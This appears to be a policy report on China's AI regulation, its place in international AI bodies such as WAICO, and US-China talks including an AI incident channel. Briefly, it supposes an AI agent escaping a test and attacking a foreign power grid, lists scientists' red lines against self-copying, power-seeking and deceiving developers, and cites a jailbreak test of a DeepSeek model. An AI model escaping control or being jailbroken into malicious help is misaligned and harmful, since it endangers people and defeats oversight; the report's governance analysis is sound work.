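In the autumn, ByteDance also set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the developer MiniMax were among the contributors to Qiao and colleagues' report. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends setting limits in advance and testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment. It doesn't represent the companies' views,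 though, and none of them has to follow it.

### Lenient or strict?

Zhang argues that China's AI laws are lenient and serve mainly as a signal. Between 2020 and 2022 the government had punished its technology companies so suddenly that it scared investors. With a mild law on generative AI, Beijing showed them that it now wanted the industry to grow, and signaled to ministries and local governments that they should help. In her view such laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public".

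She expects leniency partly because the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt the state too. The state also became more anxious to keep up because of American chip controls, and more anxious for growth because of the weak economy in 2023. She thinks lenient regulation could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones but increase the risk of accidents.

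China loosened its generative AI measures between the draft and the final version. The draft of April 2023 covered research and development, required generated content to be true and accurate, gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned material, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version of July 2023 dropped the deadline and the specific fines, exempted research, and required only effective measures to improve accuracy. Promoting AI innovation is still the first priority in version 3.0 of the safety framework.

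An American start-up can release a chatbot as soon as it is ready, whereas a Chinese one has to wait for approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Some industry experts have also warned that Chinese companies' duties, such as moderating content, could hold back innovation.

Both views are partly right, because they concern different risks. China is much stricter than California about what a chatbot tells the public, but California is stricter about what a frontier model might enable someone to do, which China leaves mostly to voluntary guidance. Counting obligations without considering which risks they address will make China look very strict.

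Zhang's claim about the public has also become less accurate since 2024, because the labelling rules and the rules on AI companions protect ordinary users. The companion rules became tougher on at least one point before they took effect. The December 2025 draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent, but the final version bans AI partners for minors outright. Her description is still accurate for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

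If Beijing decided to regulate those risks, it could move quickly. The CAC already examines public chatbots before launch, and TC260 could add a test of hacking ability to the standard companies must meet. The test would not cover models built only for internal use or for release abroad unless the government also widened the scope of its measures.

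## Which international bodies and declarations include China?

China takes part in most AI bodies that are open to every country, and it signed the main declaration at three of the four AI summits held since 2023. It is not in the smaller groups in which the United States and its allies compare safety tests and write codes for developers. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) without the United States, Britain or any EU country. None of these bodies can order a developer to hold back a model.

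### The argument over Bletchley

Britain's governing party was divided over the country's invitation to China in 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and couldn't be trusted with it. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to include at least trying to engage every leading AI power.

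Britain split the summit into two parts. Chinese officials joined the discussions on the first day, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. A smaller group met without China on the second day, when ten countries and the EU backed a plan for governments to help test powerful new models before and after release.

The declaration committed China and the other signatories only to study the risks of frontier models together, develop their own policies and meet again. The practical work on testing went to the group that China wasn't in, so Truss's side got much of what it wanted despite losing the argument over the invitation. China kept a link to the scientific work by nominating an expert to the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*.

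### Seoul and the safety institutes

The same ten countries and the EU met again at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and study their risks. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) lists the founders as Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. The network was meant to align its members' research, testing and standards. Kenya had joined by the first meeting that November, so membership was not limited to rich countries. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name.

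China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement that 27 countries and the EU issued there. The statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration but no more binding. Its signatories said they would work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. The Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the separate pledge for companies.

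Li and Li, two scholars writing in a Chinese state newspaper, say that China wanted to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set global norms. That may explain why China did not sign the statement. It is a less convincing explanation for China's absence from the network, because nothing suggests that the founders offered it a place. China also had no obvious institution to put forward at the time. It announced a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025, and that is a coalition of existing Chinese institutions rather than a government testing agency.

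China isn't in the G7, so it had no part in writing the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published in October 2023 under its Hiroshima process. It also doesn't belong to the wider group of countries that later endorsed the process.

### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among about 60 countries that signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

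The Paris statement, which China signed and Britain did not, contained much less about dangerous abilities than the one China had declined to sign in Seoul nine months earlier. China's signature therefore doesn't show that it had become keener on AI safety than Britain. China has tended to sign texts about access and development, both of which it already wants.

All three governments and more than 80 others endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and wider access to the technology, and described its initiatives as voluntary. At the summit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. American endorsement of such a declaration evidently doesn't imply support for international rules, and Chinese endorsement may not either.

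### The United Nations

China says global rules on AI should be made at the UN, which is a favorable forum for Beijing. Every country has a vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries. In 2024, more than 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution there on AI capacity-building, according to Li and Li.

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can make rules, and both cover only civilian AI, as stated in a draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025).

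The United States still objected strongly, but the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a news report republished by LexisNexis. The vote was 117 to 2, with China in favour and only Paraguay siding with the United States. The members, who include Chinese and American scientists, serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. By July the panel had issued a preliminary report, in which it promised to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

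This is the reverse of the safety institutes' network, where the United States takes part and China doesn't. The UN panel can reach scientists in both countries, but it has no access to companies' unreleased models. The United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers, also disputes the panel's role.

China has been less consistent in endorsing declarations on military AI, which governments discuss in separate forums. It endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023 but not the follow-up document in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a third document in Spain, but China and the United States did not.

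### From an initiative to an organisation

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and criticised exclusive groups. It created no institution, but Premier Li Qiang proposed one on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a 13-point action plan whose principles included development, safety and controllability, and respect for sovereignty.

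Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". The organisation's headquarters is in Shanghai.

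RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the new body's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source AI. None of these involves inspecting developers or restricting models, and supporting open-source AI could conflict with limits on releasing the weights of dangerous models.

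Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the organisation's voting rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article in the newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in a council, which seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. If 38 members voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so China could not pass or block one alone. The organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI.

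Sytnik doubts that equal votes mean equal influence. Most countries can discuss the rules for AI, but only a few control the models, computing power, data and standards. Within WAICO, China has far more of all four than any other member. A small country that relies on Chinese models and training may be reluctant to vote against China.

### Who joined and who did not

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the organization has 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The rest are 10 African countries, including Ethiopia and Cameroon, and 12 other Asian countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

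Nine more countries had signed by mid-August, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Eight of them were Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to a notice on Fudan University's website, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first of the 38 signatories to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

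India's absence probably does the most damage to WAICO's claim to represent the countries the West has left out. India has the world's largest population and hosted the New Delhi summit, and several of its BRICS partners have signed. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian magazine, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group, but is not among the nine countries named in an AI declaration by the group's leaders, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. All nine have signed the WAICO agreement.

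### Inside or outside the UN's orbit

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony and spoke at the conference the next day. He called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some respectability, but WAICO is not a UN agency. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

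China presents the two as compatible. A week after the signing, it took a position paper on "digital sovereignty" to a UN meeting on information security, arguing that each country has the right to choose its own path in developing digital technology. This principle makes it easy for governments with very different politics to join WAICO, but hard for WAICO to tell any of them what their companies may build.

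### WAICO's place among 15 bodies

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other institutions and documents. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each body on how widely it admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership, and on what it emphasises. For the second measure they gave marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of several principles and combined five of them:

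orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue together scored 0, the Bletchley Declaration scored −1 and the EU AI Act scored −2. WAICO also scored the maximum of 1 for breadth of membership. Only Xi's 2023 initiative was in the same corner of the map, so Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing institution combined open membership, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development.

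The formula may exaggerate the contrast. Because it subtracts safety from development, a body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear on the same side as WAICO. The researchers also assigned the marks themselves, without testing whether others would give the same ones, and scored WAICO on its stated intentions because it did not yet exist.

They made three predictions, however, that can be checked now that the agreement has been signed. The first was that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and it did. The second was that it would set no political condition for membership, which fits what is publicly known of the agreement. The third was that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. The overlap is small, though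 it includes at least Brazil and Serbia.

WAICO's lowest score, one out of five, is already out of date. The score was based on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and by December it had at least three of these.

### A forum or a rival?

Supporters say WAICO gives a voice to countries that Western bodies have ignored. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, an opinion article on a Chinese state website, Hasan Muhammad (2026) sees it as a sign that governance is becoming more representative. The comparison by Guey and colleagues gives this view some support, because none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies they examined made closing the gap in AI capacity a central aim. At the launch, Xi promised developing countries an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries and 5,000 AI training places over five years, whereas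 the Bletchley summit offered them no training places. Divided among more than 100 developing countries, the 5,000 places come to fewer than ten a year for each.

Others see the launch as a bid for power. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls it a step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technologies. Some of WAICO's supporters also see it this way. The Russian newspaper Izvestia covered the launch under a headline stating that Russia and China had created an AI alliance as a counterweight to the West.

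WAICO can fit both descriptions, but so far its activities fit the first better. Training officials in Togo, for example, does not weaken the safety institutes' network. Guey and colleagues call WAICO "a caucus with an address" and think it will work mostly as a place where developing countries agree on a common position and then take it to larger forums.

WAICO could become a rival to existing international bodies if it promoted separate Chinese-backed technical standards. Companies would then face the fragmentation that Lancieri and colleagues expect from competing blocs. If WAICO instead helped its members adopt the standards that international bodies already publish, a company could sell one product in more countries.

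Washington may also deepen the split. According to Stanciuc, it was drafting a letter in August telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. The American camp includes Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, expects countries to refuse to choose, because they depend on different partners for different parts of the technology. Brazil and Serbia have so far behaved as she predicts. But a country that needs American chips might be unable to refuse if Washington made access to them depend on its choice.

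For the most dangerous models, WAICO's membership matters more than either reading of it. China is the only member whose developers work close to the frontier. A rule on releasing model weights would also have to cover American developers, who fall outside WAICO. The safety institutes' network includes the United States but not China. Of the bodies and meetings below, only the summits and the UN bring both countries together.

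| Body or declaration | China's status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Non-binding |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Not a member | Voluntary code for developers |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Non-binding |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Not a member | Technical cooperation |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed; US and Britain declined | Non-binding |
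| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed, as did US and Britain | Non-binding |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Supports both; US opposed the panel | Advisory |
| WAICO, 2026 | Founder and first to ratify | Treaty that creates an organisation; no known limits on developers |

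## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, to hold a dialogue on AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments have confirmed these commitments, but none is a treaty, and neither country has promised to limit or delay any AI model.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

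In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

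China co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building that July. Neither resolution was binding.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part. Beijing probably gave up little by agreeing, since no government is known to want a computer to decide on a nuclear launch. The statement covers only the final decision, so either country could still use AI in its early-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the person who decides.

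### Beijing, May 2026

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to revive their official talks with a new round on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a reason to hold them even if they produce no agreement, but China would presumably learn about American weaknesses too.

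Two months later, on 21 July, Reuters reported that the governments were planning a dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed the plan to American anxiety about WAICO, which China had just founded with 28 other countries. But the commentators had an obvious interest in that explanation, and Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks before WAICO existed.

### Washington, September 2026

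Trade negotiators prepared the September summit. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside economic matters with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they considered sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

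Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government announced the results separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
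| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | They agreed to establish one | The same |

The governments agree on the substance, but the difference in dates could matter, because an exchange in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one.

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so readers of the American text could think the channel is only for some future technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's statement a day later still used "AI", and so did Xi in November.

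At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They announced no such document for AI incidents.

### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments published a memorandum that specified its routes and equipment and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 they added a requirement to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

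An AI channel would need similar details. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts breaking into a Guangdong power company's computers. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers and can't tell whether anyone ordered it.

Officials in Washington first need a threshold for deciding whether to report the incident. It must be high enough to keep routine break-ins from swamping the channel, but low enough that the warning arrives before the damage is done. AI incidents are harder to define than nuclear ones, because an escaped agent can look like an ordinary hacker for days. Officials also need the company to tell them about the incident. California's law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

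The channel also needs named contacts on duty day and night who can understand a technical warning and reach the people able to act on it. Bessent and He led the September talks, but a finance ministry and a trade negotiator are not the obvious choices for stopping a cyberattack.

Each side then has to authenticate the message, for example with codes exchanged in advance. AI makes this more important because it can imitate an official's voice and writing. A forged warning could lead a government to shut down its networks or to treat an accident as an attack.

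Finally, somebody has to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Governments could agree to answer without having to admit fault. If China were attacked, a reply within an hour that the Americans had not ordered the attack and were trying to stop it might be enough to prevent retaliation.

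Neither government has published any of these four elements for the AI channel. As Berkowitz pointed out in September, nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since added only that the channel is for "serious" incidents. The governments may have agreed on more in private, and they would have good reason to keep authentication codes secret. They have less reason to hide the threshold for incidents, because companies need to know what to report.

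Governments might send few warnings even through a well-designed channel, because admitting that a model has escaped also reveals how capable the model is and how badly its developer guarded it. A government would have the strongest reason to warn the other side when that side was about to discover the incident anyway and might mistake it for an attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would give China a version of the technical cooperation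 it misses by being outside the network of AI safety institutes, but Bessent's speech does not show that China has agreed to it.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump asked for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting.

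Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in either government's September wording on AI, in the Chinese state news agency's account of the Shenzhen meeting, or in any known official text. AI was also not among the main commitments in the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin the same day. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) sums up that declaration as UN reform, more fuel, officials' immunity from international courts, and the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war.

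As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November. It would be a little surprising if the AI round had also taken place but was not announced, so it was more probably delayed.

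### Humans in military decisions

The broadest commitment of the year is known only from Bessent's account. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

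A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second. Later in the same interview, Bessent spoke only of launching a "major military operation", so the narrower reading is safer. Under that reading, both armed forces could keep building autonomous weapons as long as a person ordered the operation in which they were used.

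Xiong's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. Xi's general statements about human control are compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi has also applied them to civilian AI. The 2024 Lima statement covers much less but is better evidence of an agreement because both governments published it.

### Trump's opposition to global rules

At the APEC summit, Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, EconoTimes reports. In September, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times.

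A dialogue with China is consistent with this position because it gives no other country a vote and requires nothing of American companies. Xi, by contrast, called in July for shared international rules and technical standards.

A government that rejects global rules could still join an effective agreement. A rule on releasing the most dangerous models mainly has to cover American and Chinese developers, and two governments could agree on it faster than 190. The larger obstacle is that the United States and China have not agreed on any rule for developers.

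Other countries would also have to trust the United States and China. A hospital in Brazil, for example, could suffer from an incident that Washington reported only to Beijing. American opposition will make it harder to agree on wider principles, such as the Manchester Compact that Britain has proposed for the G20 in 2027.

### Unofficial talks between scientists

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on much more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of leading researchers, mostly from China and the West. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from Tsinghua University. They attend as individuals, so the statements they sign do not commit anyone else.

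Participants at the first meeting, in England in October 2023, called on governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of ability. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists proposed five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take steps to gain undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or persistently deceive its makers about its abilities.

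In their Venice statement of September 2024, the scientists proposed ways for governments to enforce such limits. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would agree on a minimum set of preparations, including registering models and setting "tripwires", test results that trigger action. Developers would have to show their own government that a model would not cross a red line. The scientists also called for research into ways for countries to check one another's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they repeated the call for red lines that governments could verify.

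The incident channel is the official step closest to the Venice proposals. It would let governments warn each other, but the scientists also wanted domestic authorities that would know about incidents. There is no public evidence that their statement led to the channel, but Xue chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so their ideas have at least one route to officials.

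Companies have also held private talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. Such meetings let people test ideas without making concessions. Agreement among the scientists shows that a shared position is technically possible, but because they concede nothing by agreeing, it is weak evidence of whether Beijing or Washington would accept that position.

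### The chip controls and the talks

The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Biden administration had similarly tightened chip controls and restricted trade with about 140 more companies just over two weeks after the Lima statement.

Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The curbs have not ended the talks so far, since Xi still met Trump and asked for coordination on AI. If the November round was delayed, possible reasons include the chip rule, the summit itself, the American midterm elections and the scandal that had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive.

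More fundamentally, the two governments disagree about whether chips belong in safety talks. China raised American restrictions at Geneva in 2024, and its safety framework lists foreign export controls as a risk. Bessent keeps the two subjects separate. He told CNBC that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. On that view, the chip rule is itself a safety measure, and it would be foolish for the United States to give it up in return for a promise.

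Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up most of the meeting, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and they have not yet completed the tariff cuts they announced in September.

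## What are the objections to including China, and how are they answered?

Critics of including China say that it would break its promises, overtake countries that held back, learn from shared safety research and weaken the rules. Others doubt that it is racing towards advanced AI at all. China also objects to the terms on offer. The strength of each objection depends largely on what an agreement requires, since reporting accidents is a much smaller commitment for a government than limiting AI training.

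### China's record on promises

According to Abiri, Washington has argued that authoritarian competitors would ignore a strict international cap on frontier models. Countries that complied could then end up worse off than if there were no agreement.

A 2015 agreement on hacking supports the worry that China would not keep to an agreement on AI. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two men over a long hacking campaign and linked it to Chinese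 intelligence. China denied the accusations.

The 2015 agreement was easy to break and hard to enforce. It allowed spying for national security, so stealing a jet-engine design could count as either permitted or prohibited. It also gave neither government a way to inspect the other.

China has a better record under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It joined in 1991 and said in 2007 that it had ended almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), more than two years before its deadline. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Chinese officials stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had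 fallen to about their earlier level.

Foreign scientists could detect that breach without Beijing's permission. Substitutes for CFCs also existed, and an international fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. An AI agreement would need an equivalent of the air measurements, because a breach could otherwise go unnoticed for years, as hacking often does.

China might also keep an AI agreement out of self-interest. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank suspects that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a model it can't control. These concerns would give China a good reason to keep a promise to report accidents, but a weaker reason to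 keep a limit on training, since secretly breaking the limit could bring military and economic gains.

Chinese negotiators can doubt American promises too. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. The new incident channel will provide some evidence of whether both governments keep their promises, because each will sometimes learn from other sources about an accident that the other should have reported.

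### Would restraint hand China the lead?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

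AI companies have made the same argument. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state laws could weaken national security. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

The most developed version of the argument is that the American lead makes AI safer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese models are close behind, companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. The company thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave time for care and help Washington in safety talks. Bessent also said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*,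 2026).

Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but these figures come from others' research.

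*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri, responds to the idea that a country should win the AI race first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if an early lead lasts, safety rules slow development a lot, and reaching the frontier first without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri finds that leads in AI have been short-lived. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Knowledge spreads through published models and researchers who change jobs, and matching an old result gets cheaper over time. Reaching the level of GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. In more recent comparisons,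 Chinese models are still only months behind.

A short lead can support either side, however, depending on how much a few months matter. Abiri concludes that giving up safety gains very little, while an American official could conclude that there is no time to spare. Abiri accepts that giving up safety might be rational if a year's superiority were decisive. Such an advantage has become more plausible since the period Abiri's figures cover, because AI now helps to build its successors. If each generation speeds up the next, a six-month lead could grow.

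Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules is weaker. It comes mostly from other industries:

- The median time the US drug regulator took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process from 1992 onwards.
- Financial firms in Britain's regulatory sandbox raised 15% more money.
- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth in digital assets.

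The drug figures suggest that a well-organised regulator works faster than a badly organised one, but they can't show that review is faster than no review. The sandbox helped firms deal with rules they already faced. Digital assets are mainly cryptocurrencies, so the survey is weak evidence about AI developers. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules are expensive, and puts the cost of America's 2010 banking reform at more than $50 billion a year.

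The light rules now under discussion would probably be a small burden on AI developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that outside audits and checks on the location of chips would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of existing proposals. Even if that slowed progress by 1%, a developer would lose only about two days of a seven-month lead.

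A pause in training sets American companies back further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company paused for six weeks, they would lose about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

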